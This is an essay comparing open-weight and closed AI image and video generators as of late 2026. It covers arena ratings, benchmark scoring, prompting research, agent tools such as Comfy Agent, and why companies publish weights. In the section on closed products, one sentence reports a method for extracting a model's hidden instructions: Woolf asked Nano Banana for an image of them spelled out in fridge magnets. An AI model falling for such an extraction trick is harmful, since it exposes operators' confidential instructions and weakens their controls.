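Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates video and sound together. According to Google's short technical report, one network compresses the video and another compresses the audio, and the model then removes noise from the two compressed versions jointly. The estimates of the mouth and the voice can therefore depend on each other at each sampling step. The report also describes using Google's Gemini models to caption the training clips at several levels of detail, which applies OpenAI's recaptioning idea to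 video. It doesn't give the model's size or list the training data.

Academic researchers had generated sound and video jointly in 2022 with a model called MM-Diffusion, but only for short, low-resolution clips of subjects such as landscapes and dancers. Google made the approach work for ordinary scenes with dialogue. The venture capital firm a16z later judged Google's Veo 3 the best model at generating speech and sound synchronised with video. By November 2026, sound had become "a baseline expectation" for video models, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

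ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The model accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references for one video, according to VideoGen, a company that sells AI video tools. A director can supply a photo for the actor's face, a clip for the camera movement and a recording for the voice. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* explains that the model also generates several shots with cuts between them in one pass, which helps keep characters and scenes consistent. Someone using older tools would have needed an adapter for the face, a ControlNet for the pose, a program for the sound and some way to join the clips.

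ByteDance described part of the approach in its December 2025 report on an earlier model, Seedance 1.5 pro. The model's network has one branch for pictures and another for sound, and the two exchange information as they work. Seedance 2.5 followed in July 2026, also as a closed model.

Within six months, an open-weight model accepted the same inputs. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that H3 takes nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, the same as Seedance 2.0. By then Alibaba, once a leading supplier of open-weight video models, had moved away from open releases. Pinggy's *AI video generation* reports that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 accepts up to 20 references and makes 30-second clips, but that the company has not published its weights. The newest downloadable Wan model is 2.2.

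### Drawing the same face twice

Suppose a comic artist has invented a detective with red hair and a scar through one eyebrow, and needs her to appear on forty pages. With an open-weight model from 2023, the artist would train a LoRA adapter on perhaps twenty pictures of the detective from different angles. No such pictures exist yet, so the artist draws them or picks the most similar faces from hundreds of generated ones. The artist then labels each picture with a rare word, trains the adapter, and tries it at several strengths. The scar disappears if the strength is too low, and the detective always has the expression and lighting of the training pictures if it is too high. A second character requires a second adapter, and the two faces may blend when both adapters are active.

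With a model that accepts references, she uploads one good drawing and types "this woman, cycling in the rain", without training anything. In a typical open design, the software splits the reference into the same kind of pieces that make up the new picture and feeds both sets to the network. Attention compares every piece with every other, so the part of the new picture that will become an eyebrow can use information from the eyebrow in the reference. During its original training, the network processed many pairs of pictures of the same subject and learned which features to carry over.

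A new base model can make an add-on unnecessary because the laboratory does once, for all characters, the work that the artist used to do for each one. However, each picture then takes more computation. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels commonly becomes 4,096 pieces. One reference image of the same size doubles that to 8,192, so each full round of attention needs four times as many comparisons. Nine references require a hundred times as many as a picture with none. An adapter takes time to train but adds almost no computation to each picture afterwards.

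The data scientist and blogger Max Woolf has generated images of the same character with and without extra training. In September 2022 he used Textual Inversion to teach Stable Diffusion to draw "Ugly Sonic", a film studio's first design for the video-game hedgehog, which the studio withdrew after fans complained. In November 2025 he gave Nano Banana pictures of the character and asked for an image of Ugly Sonic shaking hands with Barack Obama.

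Adapters still offer control that a reference image doesn't. The artist can set the strength to 0.6, or switch the adapter off for the last few sampling steps so that it affects the face but not the finish. Twenty training pictures can include the back of the detective's head, which a model given a single portrait has to invent. An adapter can also learn things that are hard to show in one picture, and a16z mentions Wan's range of LoRAs for particular styles, motions and effects. Nobody can replace the adapter while she is partway through her comic.

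### What a service learns from its customers

Midjourney normally makes four pictures for each prompt, and the customer picks one to enlarge or vary. Each click is a small vote for one picture over three others. A company can turn such votes into a score by training a second network, a reward model, to give each picture $x$ a number $r(x)$ that predicts which one people will choose:

$$P(x_1 \text{ chosen over } x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_1) - r(x_2))}}$$

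If two pictures have the same score, the predicted chance is 50%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 73% for the higher-scoring one. The company can then fine-tune the generator to produce pictures that score highly.

The best public evidence that training on people's votes improves image generators comes from votes that researchers collected themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues observed in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) that usually only companies could gather such data on a large scale, and that the companies didn't share it. So the researchers built a free web app in which people generated pictures and chose between them, and published more than half a million examples. Researchers at Salesforce and Stanford fine-tuned SDXL on an enlarged version with about 850,000 pairs, and human judges preferred the result to the original model.

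A popular service can collect far more user feedback than the Pick-a-Pic dataset contains. OpenAI said that 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week of GPT-4o's image generation. By default, OpenAI may train on activity in the consumer version of ChatGPT, though customers can opt out. Even if only one image in a thousand came with a usable sign of approval, that week would have supplied over 700,000 examples, more than the whole Pick-a-Pic dataset.

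Votes from millions of people favour whatever most of them like, which can give a service a recognisable house look. Midjourney responded by adding personalisation, in which a customer rates pairs of pictures for a few minutes and the model adjusts to that person's taste. This has been on by default since version 7, in 2025. A hobbyist could do something similar by training an adapter on favourite pictures, but wouldn't have other customers' ratings to build on.

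Companies can also combine private feedback with somebody else's open weights. Utopai Studios, a film company, built its Utopai X model on H3 and uses it in its own production system. According to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), directors and artists on more than 20 film projects comment on which shots work, and the company uses their comments to develop the next version. The article, which reads like promotion, reports that Utopai X beat H3 in seven of ten categories. If so, some of the gains from publishing H3 have gone to a company that keeps its own improvements private.

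### What customers of closed products find out

People without access to a model's weights can still experiment with it. In *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation* (2025), Woolf found that pictures tended to have better composition when he asked for a "Pulitzer-prize-winning cover photo", and that the model could follow long lists of rules in formats such as Markdown and JSON. He also got it to reveal parts of its hidden instructions by asking for a picture of them spelled out in fridge magnets.

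Anyone with access to Nano Banana could use these discoveries the same day. Woolf suspected that the model handled structured prompts well because Google had trained the underlying language model on a lot of code, but without the weights he couldn't look inside the network to check. Everything he learned was therefore advice about what words and pictures to give the model.

Such advice also depends on the model's owner. Midjourney lets customers add a number to a prompt to select one of a huge range of ready-made looks. Customers try numbers at random and publish lists of the good ones. In June 2025, Midjourney changed the system behind the numbers for version 7, but it chose to keep the previous system running, so customers could still get their old looks by adding a setting.

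### How an arena turns votes into a rating

To compare finished pictures and clips, most people in the field look at arenas. An arena shows a voter two results from the same prompt without naming the models, and the voter picks the better one. The site then gives each model a rating, usually called an Elo rating after the system that chess players use, so that differences between ratings match the votes as closely as possible. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted share of votes for A is

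$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 50-point lead gives an exponent of −0.125, and 10 to that power is 0.75, so the share is 1/1.75, or about 57%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. This formula is the same as the reward model's, but on a different scale.

A rating is more useful than a count of wins because it accounts for the strength of the opponents. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported early standings in which Midjourney v6 had won 71% of its matches, but most of those were against weaker models. Its rating was only 20 points higher than Stable Diffusion 3's, which implies it would win just 53% of matches between the two.

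PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* treats models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. That is sensible advice for choosing a product, but it confuses small differences with uncertain ones. When each model has thousands of votes and a margin of error of about 9 points, a 50-point lead is almost certainly real, even though the weaker model still wins three times in seven.

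Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. Arena (2026), the best-known voting site, describes H3 as having "95% of the frontier score" for making video from text. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would raise that to 97% without changing any votes. The 85-point difference is more informative because it means voters would prefer the leader to H3 about 62% of the time.

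### Open and closed models in late 2026

Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led that board on 1 December 2026 with 1,541 points. H3, the highest-ranked open-weight model, was eleventh with 1,456. Google's model was also slightly cheaper, at a median of $0.70 per video against $0.80 for H3.

H3 does much better in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It came first with 1,140 points in *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking for turning a still image into a video with sound. The next six models were within 19 points, so the seven were effectively tied. The two sites set different tasks, and Arena invites the public to vote, while Artificial Analysis used a private group of evaluators for this ranking.

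H3's scores may also overstate the quality of what people can run at home. MiniMax withheld both the component that produces high-resolution video and the one that expands prompts. Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax's own API price beside the score, so it presumably tested the hosted service, perhaps with prompt expansion. It rated a 768-pixel version, so it presumably did not use the high-resolution component.

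Open models have only recently come close to the best closed ones, and very few of them have done so. On an older Artificial Analysis board, *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, whose newest entry dates from May 2026, the best open-weight model had 976 points and Seedance 2.0 had 1,211, which means voters would have preferred Seedance about 79% of the time. In the company's later *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranking, H3 has 1,159 points and Pika H3 Flex, apparently a derivative, has 1,124, while the next model, LTX-2.5 Fast, has 939. In the equivalent ranking for animating images, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 and Hyperflow H3 are also about 200 points ahead of the rest. If MiniMax had not published H3, open models would still be far behind.

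For still images, closed models have a clear lead. In September 2026, the 17 highest-rated models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* were all closed. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had 1,195 points and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1,035, which implies that voters would choose OpenAI's picture 72% of the time. In November, MiniMax's H3-Image took the lead among open-weight models for both generation and editing, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026).

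Arena's results are similar. In its art category in late November, Qwen-Image-2.1 had 86% of the leader's 1,422 points. At that gap of about 200 points, the leader would be expected to win about three in four votes between the two. On the site's overall image board, the highest-ranked Chinese model was ByteDance's closed Seedream 5.5, in eleventh place with 1,296 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), so no Chinese open-weight model was in the top ten.

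Artificial Analysis also lists release dates, which give a rough idea of how long each closed model led in text-to-image generation.

| Closed model | Released | Rating | First open-weight model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5 (776), February 2024 | 5 months |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1,010 | Ideogram 4.0 Quality (1,011), June 2026 | 14 months |
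| Nano Banana | August 2025 | 986 | FLUX.2 [dev] (1,000), November 2025 | 3 months |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1,100 | None by September 2026 | Over 10 months |

The table covers only generation, so it understates Nano Banana, which people valued mainly for editing. The ratings also shift over time. GPT Image 2 led Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3-Super in its "agentic" setting by 109 points on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis board and by 178 points on the September board. The predicted share of votes for OpenAI's model against Nvidia's rose from 65% to 74%, although both entries kept the same names. New prompts, different voters or a change in the calculation could each explain the increase. Delays of a few months in the table could easily shrink or grow for the same reasons.

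### When a refusal scores zero

According to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), H3 came first with 71.46 points when SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, ranked models that turn images into video on 23 October 2026. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 scored 66.63, Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63, and Kling V3 Pro, from the video company Kuaishou, scored 64.06. Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash scored 67.38, but SuperCLUE included foreign models only for comparison.

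Some of these models didn't complete every task. Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 ran into restrictions on showing real people, limits on the length of clips, or content checks, and SuperCLUE gave them zero for each task that they couldn't finish. If the total is a plain average, a model that fails to complete a fraction $b$ of the tasks and averages $m$ points on the others scores

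$$(1 - b)\,m$$

If restrictions blocked just under 10% of Seedance 2.5's tasks, its score on the rest would match H3's 71.46. For Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, the figure is just under 6%. Restrictions could plausibly have blocked that many tasks, because the test starts from photographs, many of which could show people. H3's lead over either model could therefore come from better video, looser restrictions, or both.

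The zeros are fair if the reader wants to compare products. Someone who wants to animate a photo of her late grandmother gets nothing from a service that refuses, however good its model is, and a limit on clip length also limits the product. But a refusal isn't evidence that ByteDance or Google can't make the clip, so the ranking doesn't show which laboratory has the better model.

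## Is the open community faster, and do its findings hold up?

Comparing the speed of open and closed development raises the same difficulty as SuperCLUE's ranking, because a product doesn't necessarily show everything its maker can do. Outsiders usually know only when closed laboratories release their products, so the comparison has to start with release dates.

### Four functions and their dates

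In the table below, a tool counts as usable from the day a stranger could download it or sign up, follow the instructions, and get reasonably reliable results with a subject of their choice. The rule permits rented computers, paid services and public test versions, but not waiting lists. A positive number means the open tool came first.

| Function | Open tool | Closed product | Open lead in months |
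|---|---|---|---|
| Following an outline or depth map | ControlNet, 11 February 2023 | Adobe's Structure Reference, 26 March 2024 | 13 |
| Repeating a character | DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion, 6 September 2022 | Midjourney's Character Reference, 11 March 2024 | 18 |
| Editing by instruction | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], June 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, March 2025 | −3 |
| Video with sound | An open-weight model, by May 2026 | Veo 3, May 2025 | Between −12 and 0 |

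ControlNet's release date is fairly firm. Lvmin Zhang uploaded the first weights to Hugging Face on 8 February 2023 (lllyasviel, *ControlNet*, 2023). The code became public three days later, according to the software newsletter Changelog Nightly (*ControlNet, ControlNet, awesome-chatgpt-prompts, ChatGPT and more!*, 2023). The files on Hugging Face include versions for edges and depth. Adobe (2024) announced Structure Reference, which copies the layout of an existing picture, on the day it added the feature to its Firefly web app.

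The date for repeating a character depends more on the rule. According to XavierXiao's instructions, in a copy on GitHub (2022), the tool is run with typed commands, and training takes about 15 minutes on two A6000s, which are professional graphics cards. Someone could rent those, so the tool meets the rule. If the rule required a gaming card and a graphical interface, the date would be later, but probably not by enough to put an 18-month lead in doubt.

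Which side was first at editing by instruction depends on what counts as usable. InstructPix2Pix could follow editing requests in November 2022, 28 months before Google's model, but it could change far too much of the picture. Counting it as usable changes the result from a closed lead of three months to an open lead of more than two years. Similarly, the open-source MMAudio would come before Veo 3 if adding a soundtrack to a finished clip counted as video with sound.

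The table doesn't include extending a picture beyond its edges. OpenAI offered this by September 2022, when Stable Diffusion's weights had been public for only about a month, so a lead for closed developers would be poor evidence of how fast people work once they have a model.

### What release dates leave out

The open community beat Midjourney by 18 months, but it used a method from Google, whose researchers had it working first. Adobe may also have had some form of outline control long before March 2024, but outsiders can't check.

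Midjourney was late even though it knew what people wanted. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Recreate the Same Character Across Different AI Images* (2024) described Character Reference as something users had been "crying out for". Midjourney was building a feature that was easier to use than DreamBooth but less exact. The customer adds the web address of one picture to the prompt and chooses a strength from 0 to 100. At 100, the model copies the face, hair and clothes, and at 0 it focuses on the face.

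Midjourney's founder, David Holz, warned that the feature wouldn't copy exact dimples, freckles or T-shirt logos and wasn't designed for photos of real people. VentureBeat's *Midjourney debuts feature for generating consistent characters across multiple gen AI images* reprinted this warning and tested the feature by trying to put a bald man with an eyepatch into a white tuxedo. At a strength of 8, the tuxedo appeared but the eyepatch was gone, and a further edit put the patch on the wrong eye. DreamBooth, by contrast, can learn what a real person looks like. Some of the 18 months went into making a product that needs no training, which XavierXiao wasn't trying to do.

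The length of the open community's lead also depends on what counts as a closed product. In late 2022 the phone app Lensa sold portraits made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on customers' selfies. Counting Lensa as closed would cut the lead from 18 months to about three, although it depended on Stable Diffusion's open weights.

Failed projects distort the picture in another way. Suppose 24 independent groups are each trying to build the same tool, and each would take two years on average, with widely varying results. If the finishing times follow an exponential distribution, the expected time until the first group finishes is the average time $T$ divided by the number of groups $n$:

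$$\frac{T}{n} = \frac{24 \text{ months}}{24} = 1 \text{ month}$$

A company's team that averages six months, with the same kind of variation, is four times as fast as any of these groups, yet one of the groups will finish first six times out of seven. People who want the tool get it sooner, but not because hobbyists work faster, and the effort takes far more labour than anyone sees. For example, ComfyUI Wiki's headlines from October 2026 include two separate adapters that make the camera circle a subject in MiniMax's H3. The site lists only releases, so anyone who tried to make a third and gave up doesn't appear. Companies also abandon projects, usually without announcing it.

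The choice of functions is also a problem, because people remember the ones that led to a successful product, and partisans remember their own side's. A ComfyUI enthusiast could add node editors to the table. CoRRiENTE's *アドビ、Fireflyにノード型自動化「グラフ」とノーコード開発「ビルダー」追加。AIエージェントも導入* (2026) reports that Adobe put its first one into public beta on 10 November 2026. That was 46 months after ComfyUI appeared, although Adobe was probably not the first company to sell one. Someone who prefers closed models could add videos that use fifteen references at once. Even if all four functions in the table had favoured the same side, the evidence would be weak, because four coin tosses all match one time in eight. A fairer test would settle the list before anyone looked up a date, perhaps by asking illustrators and film-makers what they needed.

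With those reservations, the dates mainly suggest that the open community is faster at turning published methods into usable tools. Once a method and suitable weights were public, outsiders had a working tool within days, while Adobe and Midjourney took more than a year to offer something comparable. There is little evidence here that the community originated the methods, since DreamBooth came from Google and ControlNet from Stanford. Companies also trained the open-weight models that caught up on editing. The two groups were not competing on hardware work, so their speed there can't be compared.

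The table leaves out settings and uses, where both sides can find the same trick without anyone knowing who was first. The H3 user, for example, made quick, damaged clips as drafts. ByteDance's closed Seedance 2.5 has a similar draft mode, which previews a clip at low resolution and then renders the final version from the draft. ComfyUI had nodes for this mode by late October 2026, but ByteDance could have known the trick for years.

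### When negative prompts take effect

Negative prompts are a good test of whether the open community's recipes work, because they are widely used but few people have compared pictures made with and without them.

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies when a negative prompt starts to take effect in Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers used ten pairs of prompts, ten random starting points and 30 sampling steps. Some of the negative prompts were objects to remove, such as "glasses", and others were qualities to avoid, such as "ugly". At each step, they measured how strongly the network connected the negative word with parts of the picture, compared with a related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman".

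The negative words took effect late. The measure peaked at the fifth step for objects and levelled off at about the tenth for adjectives. In one example, the word "glasses" in an ordinary prompt settled on the woman's head within four steps, but as a negative prompt it didn't settle there until the eighth. The network makes its two estimates separately, and they affect each other only through the subtraction that follows, so the negative prompt can't remove the glasses until a face has appeared.

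Timing can determine whether the method works. In a successful attempt to remove a potted plant, the network's attention reached the plant between the fourth and seventh steps. In a failed attempt to remove an object, attention reached the right corner only at the eighth step, when the object was nearly complete.

Applying a negative prompt too early can add the object it is meant to remove. Ban and colleagues found a picture in which the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but did draw them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps. They argue that subtracting an object's features from a plain background leaves a pattern in the object's shape, which the network then develops into a real object. They suggest applying the negative prompt only in the middle of the process, which also disturbs the rest of the picture less.

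Users were therefore right that negative prompts can remove things, but the usual practice of applying them from the first step isn't ideal. The evidence for the stock lists is weaker, because it comes from only ten prompt pairs and measures attention rather than whether people prefer the pictures. The network may respond strongly to "extra digit" without drawing better hands.

Good advice can also stop working when models change. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that negative prompts improved picture quality, but that no existing method for generating a picture in one step supported them effectively. Ordinary guidance left visible defects in one-step models' pictures. The paper proposes a way to restore negative prompts without further training. Until people adopt something like it, users who switch to a one-step model can't expect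 their old negative prompts to work as well.

### Do "quality words" improve pictures?

Early users of image generators also added prompt words that had little to do with the subject. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) calls them quality boosters and gives examples such as "masterpiece", "#wow" and "trending on artstation", which refers to a website where artists show their work. Newcomers who don't know such terms have to rely on "brute-force trial and error", a phrase *Prompting AI Art* (2023) takes from earlier research on prompt writing.

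Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022), in *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, tested these words on Stable Diffusion. They took the 100 most popular words from prompts on the model's Discord server and 72 plain descriptions of portraits, landscapes, animals and other subjects, then generated four pictures for each description and set of words. Paid raters on the crowdsourcing site Toloka, which employed both researchers, compared two sets of four pictures side by side and chose the more attractive one without knowing which words had produced it. To catch careless raters, the researchers mixed in pictures from DALL-E Mini, a much weaker model, and removed people who preferred those pictures too often.

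Testing every combination of 100 words was impossible, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It started with an empty set and a set of the 15 most popular words. It repeatedly took the two highest-ranked sets, swapped part of one with part of the other, made occasional random changes, and sent the result to the voters. After 56 rounds on 60 of the descriptions, the researchers tested the results on the other 12. The figures below are average ranks, where 56 is the best.

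| Words added to the prompt | 60 descriptions used in the search | 12 other descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.42 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.25 | 12.50 |
| The set that did best on the 60 | 43.60 | 38.00 |
| The set that did best on the 12 | 39.32 | 46.00 |

The community was right that adding such words helped. Its 15 favourites beat a plain description, but they lost to most of the sets that the search produced. Pavlichenko and Ustalov estimated that the most important phrase was "colorful background", which is really an instruction about the content of the picture. "Trending on artstation" was part of the winning set but mattered less than its popularity suggested.

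Ranks don't measure how much better the pictures looked, and a set's rank depends on the other sets in the comparison. A gap of 29 places could mean an obvious improvement or a slight one that voters noticed consistently. The results also come from a 2022 model trained on web captions. The winning set included "octane render", the name of a graphics program, and a model trained on long machine-written descriptions may not respond to that phrase in the same way.

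The last two rows of the table show that a set of settings that wins on some descriptions can rank lower on others. The set that won on the 60 descriptions dropped by 5.6 places on the other 12, and the set that won on the 12 dropped by 6.7 places on the 60. Each won partly because it was good and partly because it happened to suit the descriptions voters judged it on, and it lost that second advantage when the descriptions changed.

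### The best of twenty pictures

A hobbyist usually introduces much more selection than this, because each picture starts from different random noise. The software generates the noise from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same noise, and a new seed can give a completely different composition.

Suppose viewers would give a model's pictures an average of 50 points, and about two-thirds of seeds would produce pictures scoring between 40 and 60. Someone makes one picture from a plain prompt, finds it dull, and adds "masterpiece" to the prompt. She then makes 20 more pictures and posts the best one beside the first.

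Assume that the word "masterpiece" has no effect at all. All 21 pictures are then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the plain one loses to the best of $N$ others is

$$P = \frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{20}{21} \approx 95\%$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will average about 69 points. Her post therefore appears to show a 19-point gain from a word that has no effect. She may be honest, because discarding bad pictures is a normal part of using an image generator.

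Careless tests can also hide real improvements. Suppose another recipe raises every picture's score by 3 points. If someone makes one picture with it and one without, from unrelated seeds, the recipe's picture will be better only 58% of the time. Many people would try it once, get a worse picture and conclude that the recipe doesn't work.

Selection also happens in who chooses to post. Suppose 100 users each run a fair, blind test of a recipe that has no effect, using five pairs of pictures. The recipe has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five, so about three users will get a perfect result. Those three are the most likely to post. If only they do, readers find three independent confirmations and no failures, even though nobody cheated or picked a favourite seed.

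### How to check a recipe

Using the same seeds with and without the recipe makes a test much more efficient. If the change is small, each pair of pictures will have a similar composition, so most of the luck cancels out. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary between seeds, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two scores in each pair. The standard deviation of the difference is then

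$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

In the example above, $\sigma$ is 10. With unrelated seeds, $\rho$ is 0 and the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1 points. If matching the seeds raises $\rho$ to 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 6.3. To measure a 3-point gain with a standard error of 1.5 points, the tester needs about 89 unmatched pairs but only 18 matched ones. She has to choose the seeds before looking at any pictures and keep all the results, because picking a favorable seed biases the comparison just as picking a favorable picture does.

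ComfyUI's saved workflows make this kind of check practical. They can include the seed, so a sceptic can remove one component and rerun the rest. Reproducing a picture shows only that the workflow made it. To test whether the component helps, the sceptic still needs to run both versions with more seeds and have someone choose between the pictures without knowing which version made each one.

Proper blind testing can take a lot of work. Ranking 56 sets of words on 60 descriptions took about 58,500 comparisons, by Pavlichenko and Ustalov's formula. Checking one recipe takes much less, and a hobbyist could do it with 20 matched pairs and a friend's help. Pavlichenko and Ustalov also published their code, pictures and votes so others could look for mistakes or continue the search.

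Developers can make some corrections without a formal experiment. XavierXiao's first DreamBooth instructions used eight generated pictures of the subject's wider class to preserve the model's ability to draw that class. By 9 September 2022, three days after creating the repository, he was recommending 100 or 200, closer to the original paper. He also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, to a tenth of the paper's value because the higher value made subjects hard to edit. Google had used Imagen, so the paper's setting could have been right for that model and wrong for Stable Diffusion. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try both settings.

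A closed laboratory's private tests on its customers may well be more reliable than a forum's tests, but outsiders can't check the results unless the company publishes the test. They can compare the finished product with others in an arena, or try a published recipe on a different model, as Stability AI did with OpenAI's machine-written captions. Neither approach would reveal whether a company ran several internal tests and reported only the most favorable one.

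Customers can at least test advice about prompting a closed model. If the service doesn't let them fix the seed, they need many more pictures for the test, and the owner may change the model before they finish.

### AI agents that build tools

The open community has its clearest lead in packaging, which consists largely of writing fairly small programs. AI agents can now do much of this work. An early example was ComfyUI-Copilot, a plugin that recommends nodes and models and can build a complete workflow. Xu, Yang and colleagues designed it for newcomers who struggled with limited documentation and wrongly configured models (*ComfyUI-Copilot*).

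On 30 June 2026 the company behind ComfyUI launched Comfy MCP, which lets AI agents search for models, run workflows and make pictures or clips on the company's servers, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy MCP* (2026). The company later released an open-source version that runs on people's own machines, which Comfy Org's *Open sourcing Comfy MCP on local* says was users' most common request. Comfy MCP works with closed companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

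Comfy Agent followed in October as an assistant inside ComfyUI itself, at first only on the company's cloud service. A user can ask it to add a stage to a workflow, fix an error or apply a product-photo workflow to twenty images. *ComfyUI’s AI Gets an AI Assistant* (Beier, 2026) points out that the user still had to supply missing models and files, and decide "whether the result is any good".

Before a run, the agent checks the connections between nodes, the model names and the required values, according to Comfy Org's documentation. These checks test only whether the workflow will run. The agent can also look at a still image, but for a video the documentation mentions only properties such as length, size and frame rate. An agent with those abilities could build a working tool for smoother motion without being able to tell whether the motion was smoother.

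It could also make seed selection worse. In its automatic mode, the agent runs workflows without asking permission each time, and Comfy Org's *Comfy Agent* advertises that it will keep going until the result is ready. A user who sees only the final picture may credit the workflow for a result that took several attempts.

The biggest change for tool building came on 4 December, when Jo Zhang (2026) announced in *Comfy Agent is now available in Desktop* that the agent could run in the desktop program, write new nodes, install them and connect them to the user's workflow. It also takes account of the user's graphics card and installed models. This feature works only on the user's own machine. Someone who wants a tool for drawing a camera path across a scene can now ask the agent for one. Previously, she had to write it herself or hope that a programmer wanted the same thing.

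Adobe responded quickly to the first part of this. In November, one month after Comfy Agent launched, it put a node editor into beta with an assistant that proposes a chain of nodes from a written request. Customers can also turn a finished workflow into a "capsule", a simple screen that lets colleagues or clients run it without seeing the nodes. According to CoRRiENTE, though, Adobe's assistant arranges existing nodes, whereas Comfy's can write new ones. With the weights and code on the same machine, a new node could even change the guidance calculation.

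Baldwin and von Hippel's analysis suggests that agents should help individual users more than firms. If a node would take $200 of a programmer's time but an agent can write it for $2 (both prices are invented), a node worth $10 to one person becomes worth making. A firm's design costs also fall, but its costs of communicating with customers and supporting the feature may fall much less.

There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening. Nobody seems to have compared how long the open community and closed laboratories take to build the same tool, and most of the reports come from people who make the agents. Comfy Org advertises an animation that one artist made in 100 hours, but doesn't estimate how long it would have taken otherwise. In a comment on Comfy Org's blog, the developer of a rival, ComfyUI - Agent Kit, described an agent that builds custom nodes and includes users' fixes,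 often before those fixes reach an official version of ComfyUI. Engineers at closed laboratories can use coding agents too, and outsiders can't count what they build.

Tools that are easy to build could also weaken the sharing that has helped the open community. If a private node takes ten minutes to make, people have less reason to search for someone else's, report its faults or publish an improved version. Thousands of people might then have slightly different tools, each tested only by its maker.

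For now, Comfy Agent, the open side's tool builder, also depends on a closed laboratory. It runs on Anthropic's models, according to Comfy Org's product page. Running a workflow on one's own computer is free, but talking to the agent costs credits because its language model runs online. Zhang reported that the default model's price had halved in a month. Comfy Org also plans to support language models on users' own machines, which would let people build tools without paying for each request.

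## Who supplies the models and who pays

Comfy Agent relies on a company's model, and nearly every adapter, quantised file and workflow described so far also depends on a base model that a company paid to train. People who build on these models have little say in whether the companies will publish the next ones.

### The price of a base model and of an adapter

Developers have published enough training times for a rough comparison of costs. The first three figures below assume that a rented data-centre card costs $2 an hour. The last is the cost reported when Stable Diffusion came out.

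| Project | Training | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A quick LoRA adapter on Replicate | 8 minutes | $0.27 |
| Hugging Face's Pokémon adapter | 5 hours on a gaming card | $10 at most |
| NovelAI's retraining of SDXL | 75,000 hours on H100 chips | $150,000 |
| Stable Diffusion | From scratch | $600,000 |

Training Stable Diffusion therefore cost as much as training 60,000 adapters for five hours each. The full gap is larger, because a company also pays for data, salaries and failed experiments, and Stable Diffusion is small by 2026 standards.

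Some model suppliers have far more money than any group of hobbyists. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the Flux models, has a team of 100 and has raised more than $450 million, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). In China, five AI video companies announced nearly 30 billion yuan of investment (roughly $4 billion) within 20 days in July 2026, as 王慧莹 (2026) reported in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？*. Not all of this money pays for training.

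### Why a company publishes its weights, and why it stops

A company that publishes weights usually hopes to sell something else. Alibaba's cloud division said it wanted AI to spread to more industries and become easier to use, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Alibaba Cloud rents out computers, so it can profit from a free model if enough of its users need somewhere to run it.

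Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, describes the free Flux models as a "sales funnel" in *Black Forest Labs Monetizes Open Weights*. A design team can try a model on its own machine, fine-tune it and see whether it is useful. The team then either buys a commercial licence or pays for the API to avoid maintaining graphics cards. Sacra's *Open Weights to Enterprise Revenue* compares this to Red Hat, which sells support and certification for free software. The comparison makes the business look somewhat better than it is, because programmers at many other organisations help write the software Red Hat supports, whereas Black Forest Labs has to pay for each new base model itself.

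Publishing a model also gets a company free engineering work. Within 24 hours of H3's release, nine chipmakers had adapted it to their hardware, and more than 100 developer communities, cloud platforms and companies had added it, according to a note of 7 August 2026 by the Chinese brokerage Huachuang Securities. One user in the Hugging Face thread about H3's licence offered MiniMax help with anything from data collection to custom training code, apparently for free.

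The drawback is that some paying customers will run the model themselves or buy it from a cheaper host. Suppose a company would earn $H$ a year from its hosted service if it kept the weights secret. Publishing them drives away a fraction $f$ of that income, and the publicity brings in a fraction $g$. Licence fees and other people's engineering are worth a further $B$. Publishing pays if

$$B > (f - g)H$$

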